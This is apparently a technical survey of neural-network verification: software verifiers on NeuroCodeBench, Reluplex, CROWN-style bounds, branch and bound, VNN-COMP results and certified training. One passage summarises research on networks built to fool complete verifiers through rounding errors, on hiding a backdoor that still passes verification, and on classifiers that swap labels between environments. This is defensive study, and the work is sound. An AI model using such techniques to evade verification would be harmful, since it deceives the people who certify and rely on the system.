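| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
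| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. CBMC solved by far the most programs, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, compared with half for a tool that guessed.

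CBMC is more useful than its error rate suggests. All of its mistakes, like those of Pinaka and UAutomizer, were false alarms, in which the tool reported a fault in a safe program. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake, whereas all 66 of CBMC's "safe" verdicts were right. CBMC also supplies a counterexample with each alarm. An engineer can run the program on the counterexample and discard the alarm if nothing goes wrong, as Manino and colleagues did with some of the alarms.

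The success rate falls quickly as the code grows from single layers to whole networks:

| Kind of program | Number | Solved correctly, average of eight tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% |
| Maths functions | 58 | 16% |
| Networks with a limit on how fast the output can change | 108 | 9.8% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% |
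| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in their input | 80 | 5.9% |
| VNN-COMP: control tasks learned by trial and error | 296 | 3% |
| VNN-COMP: probability density | 35 | 0% |

The averages don't show how much the tools differed. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control programs, and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 programs in the last row.

### Maths functions and bugs

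These tools handle maths functions poorly, even outside neural networks. A program that calls exp or tanh relies on a library, and the version of the C standard that Manino and colleagues examined lets the library's writer decide how accurate these functions are. Without the library's code, a verifier must reject the program or make an assumption about what the function returns. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 programs, apparently because it rejects any file in which it detects such functions, although only 180 of them call one. CBMC usually assumes that the function can return any number, sometimes within a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. A verifier that allows the cosine of 0 to be −1 will report faults that don't exist.

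Manino and colleagues therefore supplied the missing code from two open libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, and repeated the test. With MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while the number of programs they solved hardly changed. PeSCo did worse, going from 10 wrong verdicts to 45, and three other tools returned "unknown" on every program. Across all eight tools, wrong verdicts fell from 225 to 95, but correct ones also fell, from 793 to 716. The library's code removed many false alarms but gave the tools more to analyse.

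This is an engineering gap, and it doesn't explain the poor results on whole networks. The tools did worst on the networks from VNN-COMP, which use only ReLUs and so need none of these functions.

Some failures are even simpler. CPAChecker stopped with an error at memset, a standard C function that fills a block of memory with one value. A setting listed in the error message would have avoided the problem.

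Bugs in the verifiers also matter, as ESBMC's record on the same 912 programs shows:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high scores of 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving facts about loops. In 2022, ESBMC declared 234 unsafe programs safe. Nobody noticed the fault until the first version of NeuroCodeBench revealed it, and the developers then concentrated on correctness. The 2025 version solved more programs but again made mistakes, declaring ten unsafe programs safe. The 2026 version made no mistakes but ran out of time on 798 programs. The drop is surprising because NeuroCodeBench 2.0 had by then become part of SV-COMP, which gave developers a reason to do well on it. The researchers do not explain the drop.

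### Exact machine arithmetic and size

A verifier that uses real arithmetic represents the product of a neuron's output and a known weight as one term in a linear equation. A software verifier has to reproduce what the processor does, so it represents the individual bits of each number, lines them up before an addition, and rounds the result by the rules for 32-bit numbers. A single multiplication can turn into thousands of logical operations for the solver.

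Software verifiers also struggle with code other than neural networks. Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove that two ways of multiplying matrices give the same result once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10. That code has no trained weights and a clear specification. There is also some theoretical evidence that exact machine arithmetic makes verification harder.

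Size was a problem even for very small networks. ESBMC solved only the six simplest of the 96 polynomial programs, and the smallest network in that group has 13 parameters. Among the networks with a limit on how fast the output can change, ESBMC solved 10 of the 18 programs that use the narrowest ones, which have about 70 parameters. For the wider ones, it found some counterexamples but no proofs. Katz and colleagues had analysed ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 weights in 2017, using a verifier that reasons about real numbers.

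Size alone does not explain the software verifiers' poor results either, because network verifiers had already reached verdicts on the same networks and properties for the programs taken from VNN-COMP. Network verifiers treat the numbers as real numbers and use algorithms designed for ReLUs. The software verifiers lacked both advantages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Manino and colleagues want to adapt the algorithms to floating-point numbers and use them in software verifiers, which would show how much of the gap the arithmetic causes.

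The difficulty that comes from networks themselves is the amount of arithmetic the solver has to consider together. Doubling the width of fully connected layers quadruples the number of multiplications between one layer and the next, and slicing can remove very few of them.

### Verified networks that fail when executed

If software verifiers cannot handle whole networks, engineers have to rely on proofs that assume real-number arithmetic, and their conclusions can be false for the program that runs.

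In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such failures. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns local robustness into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. From each data set they took 32 images for which MIPVerify had proved the classifier robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and had it find the altered image that came closest to changing the classifier's answer. Then they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that image's pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, while staying inside the ball that the proof covered, and checked whether the running network changed its answer.

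They did this for five implementations of the same networks, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. The proof was false in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 of the 82 cases, no random changes were needed because the running network already gave a different answer on the image that MIPVerify had supplied.

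Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the figure of 82 in 320 doesn't measure how often ordinary proofs are wrong. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was safer here because its bounds are too loose to prove anything so close to the edge. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, they fooled CROWN as well, on all five implementations.

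Someone can design a network to make the error as large as they like. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built small networks in which rounding switches between two very different behaviours. They used MIPVerify to check whether any allowed input could change the network's answer. Such inputs existed, but MIPVerify found none in any of 8,500 variants, with any of three solvers. When they disguised the networks to look more normal, 92% to 99% still fooled all three solvers in the setting least favourable to the attack, and all of them did in the other settings. They also showed that an attacker could add such a network to a larger one to hide a backdoor, which is an input pattern that triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. The larger network would still pass verification exactly as it did before.

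Zombori and colleagues found that adding a tiny random change to the weights defeats their own attack, but they expect other attacks to be possible. In 2025, members of the same research group exploited a different weakness, the gap between the full-precision network and the deployed one. They built a classifier that can behave as verified in one computing environment and swap its two classes in another. The attack works against every sound verifier they knew of, because those verifiers correctly prove properties of the full-precision network that the deployed one may not share.

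These attacks matter more when one party verifies a network that another party built, as a certification authority might, than when a company verifies its own. Results from Manino and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens without an attacker. They dropped two of 208 programs, and for each of the other 206, at least one counterexample found with real arithmetic also worked in the C code. This doesn't show that proofs found with real arithmetic also hold for the C code, because a proof has to cover every input.

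### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is to round every bound outwards. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and both inputs of N are at most 0.999. In real arithmetic, h1 is at most 1.998, but the computer stores 2.00 when both inputs are 0.999. A verifier that rounds upper bounds up would also compute 2.00, which is a correct bound for the program. Some verifiers based on linear relaxation already do this.

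Outward rounding works only if it matches the implementation. If the bounds assume that a layer adds its inputs one after another, they may not hold when a library switches to the Winograd algorithm. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover. They also consider solving the problem in exact fractions, but the result would be valid only for a network that also computes exactly, and they knew of no machine-learning library that offers this.

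A simpler idea is to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. For an honestly trained network, this margin would probably be enough in most cases. Jia and Rinard object that the margin guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown how large it must be and a network's designer can make the numerical error larger.

### Quantised networks

Engineers can also change the network so that rounding no longer matters. A quantised network uses a small set of evenly spaced values, often 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total stays within range. Exact results are also possible on floating-point hardware if the errors are small enough. For example, if every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value on any machine.

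Quantising a network may reduce its accuracy and requires different verification methods. Cordeiro and colleagues list verifiers for quantised networks that work with bits or whole-number equations. For some binarised networks, which use only two values, one can write robustness as a purely logical formula. Quantised networks are not necessarily easier to verify, even if the proof matches the program, and in theory some are harder.

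### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs. Jia and Rinard note that both Reluplex and MIPVerify had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks, even when no one was trying to cause errors. Most verifiers also use floating-point numbers internally.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. The verifier can make a proof just as easy to check by recording its steps. For example, when both ReLUs of N are on, y = 2·x1. To show that y > 2 is impossible in this case, the verifier only has to record the instruction to double the inequality x1 ≤ 1. A small separate program can do the multiplication, obtain y ≤ 2 and confirm the contradiction. A complete proof contains a record like this for each case the verifier considered.

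By early 2025, Marabou could produce such proofs for several kinds of activation function. Its own checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors too. Researchers had written a second checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. This checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

The software verification competition also asks tools for evidence that can be checked, but the checkers are other software verifiers. Manino and colleagues relied on programs with known answers because they thought these checkers could go wrong on network code too. Even a perfect checker confirms only that the proof is right about the network as the verifier represents it, so the deployed program can still fail if it rounds differently.

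### What an ONNX file leaves open

Verifiers usually read networks from files in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which engineers also use to move networks between machine-learning libraries. The format has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what a file computes. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked its documentation in 2024, the entry for convolution described the operation in one sentence, without a formula. Other entries referred readers to the libraries that ONNX is supposed to connect. Conversion into ONNX is largely manual and unverified, and nothing translates a proof about the ONNX file back to the original program.

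A working group has begun to define a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, though Cordeiro and colleagues called its work embryonic in January 2025. A mathematical definition of each operation would give verifiers and libraries the same function for a given file. To cover rounding, the definition would also have to specify either the number format and the order of operations, or how far an implementation may deviate.

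The order of additions is easiest to fix on small devices. Manino and colleagues used tools that turn a network into a self-contained C program for a microcontroller, and the program spells out every addition. On a graphics processor, software may choose the algorithm while the network is running. An engineer must either prevent that choice, which can slow the network down, or find a proof that holds for every algorithm the software might choose.

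## Which properties of networks make them easier to analyse than programs?

The software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested treat a network like any other C program. Network verifiers do far better on many of the same problems, partly because their developers exploit the absence of features that make other programs hard to analyse. N, for example, has no loops, no pointers and no operation more complicated than max. The table lists the main advantages of a feed-forward ReLU network, the difficulty in ordinary programs that each one removes, and the limits of each advantage.

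| Difficulty in programs | Feed-forward ReLU network | Where the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Loops of unpredictable length | No loops, or loops of known length | Recurrent networks, control loops |
| Pointers, heap, threads | None | The software that runs the network |
| Many kinds of operation | Addition, multiplication by constants, ReLU | Softmax, attention, sines |
| Products of variables | Linear once each ReLU is on or off | Softmax, attention |
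| Outputs that jump | A useful gradient almost everywhere | Flat regions |
| Analysis that is hard to run in parallel | Bounds that a graphics processor can compute in bulk | Exact linear solvers, rounding |
| Code that is fixed before the proof | Weights that training can adjust | Loss of accuracy |

### Loops, pointers and threads

A program analyser often can't tell how many times a loop will run. This loop comes from a famous open problem in mathematics:

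```
while n != 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3*n + 1
```

The Collatz loop replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd one with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. It stops after 10 passes from 26 but needs 111 from 27, and nobody has proved that it stops for every positive whole number. Even for easier loops, someone has to find an invariant, as Turing did for his factorial routine.

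Albarghouthi points out that networks in practice are acyclic graphs, meaning no value feeds back into its own calculation. The code for a large network may loop over its neurons, but the number of passes is constant, so a verifier can write them all out without needing a loop invariant or a proof that the program stops.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time, do have a loop. It runs once per item, so for a ten-word sentence a verifier can replace the loop with ten copies of the network. This doesn't work if the property must hold for sentences of every length. Bollig's work includes an undecidability result for recurrent networks, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question it addresses in every case.

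Pointers cause a different kind of trouble. In C, *p means the value stored at the address p:

```
*p = 1
*q = 0
# postcondition: *p = 1
```

The postcondition fails if the pointers p and q are aliased, meaning they hold the same address, so an analyser has to work out what each pointer might refer to. The heap, the memory a program requests while running, adds locations that have no name in the program text. The network N, by contrast, computes each value once, stores it under its own name and never overwrites it.

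Two program threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a fault may appear in only one of those orders. The operations of a network can also run in different orders, but Albarghouthi notes that every order gives the same result as long as each operation comes after those that supply its inputs. This is true of the network as a mathematical function, although the library that runs it is an ordinary program, with pointers, threads and rounding.

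### A short list of operations

An analyser for C needs rules for dozens of operators, conversions between number types, and library functions, while an analyser for ReLU networks needs rules only for addition, multiplication by a constant, and max(0, z). A tool builder can put great effort into approximating the ReLU well because the same approximation works for every neuron.

A network's operations are also almost linear. Once a verifier fixes each ReLU as on or off, every output is a linear function of the inputs, and efficient solvers exist for linear constraints. Ordinary programs often multiply one variable by another, which makes their constraints nonlinear. Even Turing's routine, which uses only additions, has an invariant that contains a product, u = s · r!.

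Engineers sometimes have to change a system to keep these advantages. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a database index made of several small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handled this choice, an ordinary program branch, badly or not at all, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job. Another benchmark uses networks that predict settings for an electricity grid. Checking the settings against physical limits requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the proposers built the check into the network. α,β-CROWN still solved 63 of the 69 problems, but verifiers that calculate bounds need extra rules for sines and cosines to handle such networks.

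### Reluplex

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts with trial values and repairs the violated constraints one at a time. It cannot handle the ReLU function, max(0, z), directly. Trying every combination of ReLUs on and off would mean checking as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations for an ACAS Xu network.

Reluplex avoids most of this work by treating the value entering a ReLU and the value leaving it as two separate variables that may disagree for a while. For N, call the values entering the two ReLUs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Suppose we want to know whether y can reach 1.5. The search could run like this:

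| x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | What to repair next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 does not match z1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 does not match z2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The last row is a genuine run of N, and the search never had to consider the on and off cases separately.

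If no solution exists, the repairs might go on forever. Katz and colleagues therefore made Reluplex split a ReLU into its two cases after five repairs, a number they chose by experiment. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs. If it finds that z1 must be positive, for instance, the first ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the rest. They also borrowed a way of handling contradictions from logic solvers. If the eighth nested split reveals a contradiction that the fifth one caused, Reluplex can undo the last three splits at once.

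They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours for each:

| Solver | Solved, out of 8 | Time for each solved property |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear problems, was faster than Reluplex whenever it could avoid splitting into cases, and ran out of time whenever it couldn't. The other four are SMT solvers, and Katz and colleagues attribute these solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, so it gained some of its speed by giving up a strict guarantee of soundness. All eight properties had solutions, so the comparison tested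 how well the solvers find an input, not how well they prove that none exists.

The ten ACAS Xu properties did require proofs. Reluplex took just under 8 hours to prove property 3 for all 42 networks, about 11 minutes per network, with 52,080 splits in total. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when a much slower intruder is far away. Reluplex took about four and a half days to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It neither proved nor disproved property 7.

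In 2025, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems that VNN-COMP had drawn from these networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of the improvement must come from newer hardware, but one of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor, so much of it probably comes from better algorithms.

### Linear relaxation

Most leading verifiers now calculate bounds instead of searching for exact values. Suppose a verifier knows that the value z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give the standard linear upper bound on its output h:

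h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

The upper bound is the straight line that meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the range. For the lower bound, the verifier can use any bound h ≥ α·z with α from 0 to 1, including h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

Both ReLUs of N receive values between −2 and 2, so the upper bound is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for h1 and h2 gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

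Plain intervals gave y ≤ 4, but the true maximum is 2. The relaxation gives a tighter bound than intervals because it keeps the formulas, so x2 cancels out. It is still not exact, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both ReLUs output 1, while the line allows 1.5 for each.

CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear bounds until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs. It then takes the worst case over the allowed inputs. This mostly involves multiplying matrices, much like running the network.

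### Branch and bound

The bound y ≤ 3 is not enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. A verifier can then split one ReLU into its on and off cases and calculate a new bound for each:

| Case | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | undecided |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| h1 on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | undecided |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | proved |

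The verifier can answer the question by checking three cases instead of all four activation patterns. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the network. If a bound resolves a case after ten splits in a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, the verifier can skip up to 2²⁹⁰ patterns.

Branch and bound predates its use on neural networks. Leofante and colleagues describe its use in integer programming, where some variables may take only whole-number values. The solver first lets a yes-or-no variable take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which gives a bound on the best possible answer. If the bound does not resolve the problem, the solver tries 0 and 1 separately. A ReLU's on-off state is also a yes-or-no variable.

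The order of the splits matters. A common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. Wang and colleagues also use a newer rule, which calculates the bounds for a few of the best candidates before choosing one. In principle, the procedure always gives an answer for a ReLU network, because the bounds are exact once every ReLU has a fixed state.

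### Better bounds on graphics processors

Traditional branch and bound passes each case to a linear-programming solver, which fully accounts for the splits but is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. CROWN runs well on graphics processors, but by itself it cannot make full use of the conditions that a split adds.

Suppose a larger network contains N and computes y + 2·x2, and the verifier is looking at the case where h1 is off. The relaxation of h2 gives

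y + 2·x2 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1

The right-hand side reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, but h1 is on there, so that point doesn't belong to this case. Wang and colleagues add the missing condition to the bound with a multiplier, β. When h1 is off, x1 + x2 is zero or negative, so subtracting β·(x1 + x2) never lowers the right-hand side as long as β is not negative, and the bound remains valid. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes x2 + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum in this case.

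The slope α of the lower bound can also be adjusted. For N, the lower bounds add up to y ≥ 2α·x1. Setting α = 1 shows only that y is at least −2, while α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. But proving that y ≥ 2·x1 requires α = 1.

Each permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so a verifier can improve both with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. Stopping early gives a looser bound, but still a valid one, at least in exact arithmetic. A graphics processor can process many branches at once. Wang and colleagues report that, on a set of image-robustness problems, their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

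α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2025. Its developers have since added ways to derive extra constraints and to discard parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. They say the second addition cut running time by more than half on some control problems. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best-performing tools are converging on the same approach. A graphics processor is not essential, though, since PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without one.

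Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They scored the 2025 competition with and without a tolerance of 0.000001, and two tools swapped places in the ranking depending on whether the tolerance was applied.

### Softmax and attention

Classifiers often end with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores x₁ to xₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

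softmaxᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Softmax causes little difficulty at the end of a network. It keeps the highest score highest, so a verifier that only needs the label can leave it out. A verifier can't leave out the softmax inside a transformer, the type of network used for language models, because the attention mechanism uses it to set how much each part of the input matters. Attention also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input.

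Exponentials and products do not become linear when a verifier splits them into cases. For e^x between x = 0 and x = 1, the straight line joining the ends of the curve is 0.21 too high in the middle. Splitting the range in half reduces the midpoint errors to 0.04 and 0.07, but no number of splits removes the error entirely. Interval arithmetic also loses information about inputs shared by the factors of a product. For x in [−1, 1], it bounds x·x by [−1, 1], even though a square is never negative. A verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin, but it loses completeness, the guarantee of eventually reaching a verdict. PyRAT's claim of completeness, for example, covers only ReLU networks.

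In 2018, Leofante and colleagues found only one method that could handle softmax layers. α,β-CROWN now supports transformers, and VNN-COMP includes a benchmark with two small image-classifying transformers. To make verification feasible, the proposers gave them only two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of 200 images, PyRAT for 83 and NeuralSAT for 67. The proposers had removed images for which they could easily find an adversarial example or a proof, so these figures cover only the harder images.

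### Searching for counterexamples with gradients

A program may fail on one exact value. If a line reads "if code == 7319: crash()", trying 7318 gives no hint that the fault is nearby. A network's output, by contrast, usually changes gradually as its input changes. As Albarghouthi explains, the functions in a network need a derivative almost everywhere, because training uses derivatives to decide how to change the weights. A tool searching for a failure can likewise use derivatives to decide how to change the input.

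A search for a counterexample to the postcondition y ≤ 1 for N can start at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.1, where y is 0.6. Both ReLUs are on there, so y increases by 2 for each unit of x1 and does not depend on x2. Raising x1 to 0.6 gives y = 1.2, a counterexample after one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual form of this search, returns to the nearest allowed input whenever a step leaves the allowed region.

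The search can get stuck where small changes to the input have no effect. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, for example, both ReLUs are off and y is 0. A quarter of N's allowed inputs lie in this flat region. Tools therefore start from many random points. The search used to remove images with adversarial examples from the transformer benchmark had 1,000 starts with 100 steps each.

Searching for a counterexample usually takes much less computation than proving a property, so it makes sense to search first. NNV begins by testing a fixed number of sample inputs, and tries to prove the property only if none of them violates it. Many properties turn out to be false. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether small networks classify sentences correctly when someone rewords them or makes spelling mistakes. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems in that benchmark, proving 433 properties and finding counterexamples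 to the other 647.

However, failing to find a violation does not prove that a property holds. SobolBox, another tool in the competition, samples inputs and improves the most extreme ones by local search. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, as it did for 795 of the same 1,080 problems. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 362 of those verdicts were wrong.

α,β-CROWN's developers also built a benchmark of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are designed to escape PGD. Their tool found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT found 30 and CORA none. NeuralSAT also reported proofs for 12 of the properties and CORA for 18, which points to errors in those tools. These verdicts counted as correct in the 2025 scores without a tolerance for rounding, but as errors in the scores with one. The organisers are considering using known answers in future.

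### Training a network to be provable

Training can make a network easier to verify, because it changes the weights to improve whatever the loss measures, and that can include how easily a verifier can prove a property. This is close to adjusting the network automatically until a proof succeeds, which nobody can do for an existing million-line program. People who write critical software often choose a simple style to make proofs easier, but they have to do this by hand.

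Interval bound training is the simplest method. For each training example, it calculates an interval for every neuron's value over a small ball of inputs around the example. If the inputs to a layer have centre c and half-width r, the intervals entering its ReLUs have centre A·c + b and half-width |A|·r, where A contains the weights, |A| their absolute values and b the biases. The loss then measures the worst output the intervals allow, instead of the output for the example alone. These calculations have gradients, so training can change the weights to narrow the intervals.

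Plain intervals make N's output range look twice as wide as it is in the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0). The network max(0, 2·x1) computes the same function in this ball, and intervals give its exact range. They also prove that its output satisfies y ≤ 2 over all allowed inputs. But this network returns 0 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where N returns 1. If 1 is the right answer there, replacing N with this network makes verification easier but reduces accuracy.

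Another method adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs during training. For example, adding 2 inside both of N's ReLUs keeps them on for every allowed input. If we also subtract 4 from the output, y becomes 2·x1, and a verifier needs only one case. But the network is now linear, and at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0 it returns −2 instead of 0. In practice, training encourages stability only within a small ball around each example. Different examples can still have different activation patterns, so the network as a whole doesn't have to become linear.

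Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing its function, so the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the network computes that function. Since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), two ReLUs can replace a linear step without changing any output. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. On a VNN-COMP benchmark made with this tool, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24.

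The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and methods that raise it tend to lower ordinary accuracy. The two transformers in VNN-COMP give some idea of how much. Their developers trained both on adversarial examples found by PGD, and for one of them added a small interval term to the loss. The transformers label 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 90%. Part of that gap comes from the transformers' small size rather than their training.

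Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses larger image classifiers trained with CROWN's bounds. Even after the proposers had removed the images that CROWN could settle by itself, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 100 of the remaining 200 and found counterexamples for 29. A third benchmark contains nine networks trained in three ways, two of them intended to make verification easier. On its 180 problems, α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and only 22 proofs. The published totals combine the three kinds of training, so they don't show how much the special training helped.

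All of these methods also need someone to choose the property before training begins.

### Networks that are provable by construction

Some designs guarantee a property whatever weights training finds. A network is monotone if its output never falls when an input rises. Allowing no negative weights in any layer makes a ReLU network monotone, whatever its biases. Kaulen and colleagues describe two applications that need monotonicity: estimating how many records a database query will return and estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts. In both cases, the engineers test for monotonicity after training instead of building it into the network.

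Monotonicity makes other proofs easier. N is monotone in x1, because x1 enters both ReLUs with weight 1 and y is the sum of their outputs. The largest output must therefore occur at x1 = 1, where y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2. This proves y ≤ 2 without relaxing or splitting any ReLU. A ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone in every input, but it can only compute functions that keep their slope or become steeper as the inputs rise, so it cannot represent a quantity that levels off.

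A second design limits how fast the output can change. L is a Lipschitz bound if the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For N, L is 2 when the change in the input is measured by the largest change to either input. Since y is 1 at (0.5, 0), it must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 when neither input changes by more than 0.1. If all of a classifier's scores have the bound L, the label cannot change within a ball of radius ε around an input where the highest score exceeds the next by more than 2·L·ε, so one run of the network is enough to prove local robustness there.

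A designer can guarantee L = 1 by requiring the absolute values of the weights into each neuron to add up to at most 1, so that no layer can enlarge the largest change. But multiplying the limits of separate layers can overestimate L. For N, each layer has a limit of 2, so the product is 4, twice the true value of L. A designer who relies on such estimates restricts the network more than necessary. A low limit also makes it hard to separate similar inputs that belong to different classes.

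A third design, the two-level lattice network, takes several linear functions, finds the smallest in each of several groups, and returns the largest of those. N can take this form without the first step:

N(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

None of the four functions exceeds 2 on the allowed inputs, so neither does N. With larger groups, a verifier solves one linear problem per group instead of searching through activation patterns. VNN-COMP includes such networks, written as ordinary fully connected ones, and four general-purpose verifiers solved all 32 problems in 2025. But the competition's networks have only two inputs, and the designer of such a network has to decide in advance how many linear functions to use.

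### Networks in a control loop

A controller in a car or a drone runs repeatedly, and each of its decisions affects its next input, so the system has a loop even if the network has none. Unrolling 100 steps of a controller the size of an ACAS Xu network gives 30,000 ReLUs, plus the equations for the vehicle's motion at every step. Overestimates also accumulate from step to step, as they do from layer to layer.

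The usual solution is to use a loop invariant, as in program proofs. In the crosswind example, Daggitt and colleagues showed that if the car is on the road, it will still be on the road one step later. "The car is on the road" is therefore a loop invariant, so the network verifier only had to analyse one call of the network.

Proving that a system settles down requires a quantity that falls at every step. Turing asked the programmer to supply such a quantity to show that a program's loops stop, and control engineers call theirs a Lyapunov function. For a VNN-COMP benchmark, the developers of α,β-CROWN trained a Lyapunov function together with a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

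Here training supplied the equivalent of a programmer's annotation, and a verifier checked it. The developers had also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network so the verifier would not have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply only to that substitute, within a limited region of positions and speeds.

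## How hard is network verification in theory, and is it harder than program verification?

Branch and bound always reaches a verdict on a ReLU network eventually, but in the worst case it examines every activation pattern first. Probably no algorithm can avoid this, and papers in the field often give this theoretical limit as the reason verification is slow. Verifying ordinary programs is even harder in theory, because no algorithm can reach a correct verdict on all of them.

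### The question a verifier answers

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) define the problem as follows. An algorithm is given a network with rational weights, a list of linear inequalities about the network's inputs, and another about its outputs. It must decide whether some input satisfies the first list while the network's output satisfies the second. The second list describes a violation of the postcondition, so "yes" means that a counterexample exists. For N, the first list could restrict both inputs to between −1 and 1, and the second could be y ≥ 1.5. The answer is yes, because the input (1, 0) gives 2.

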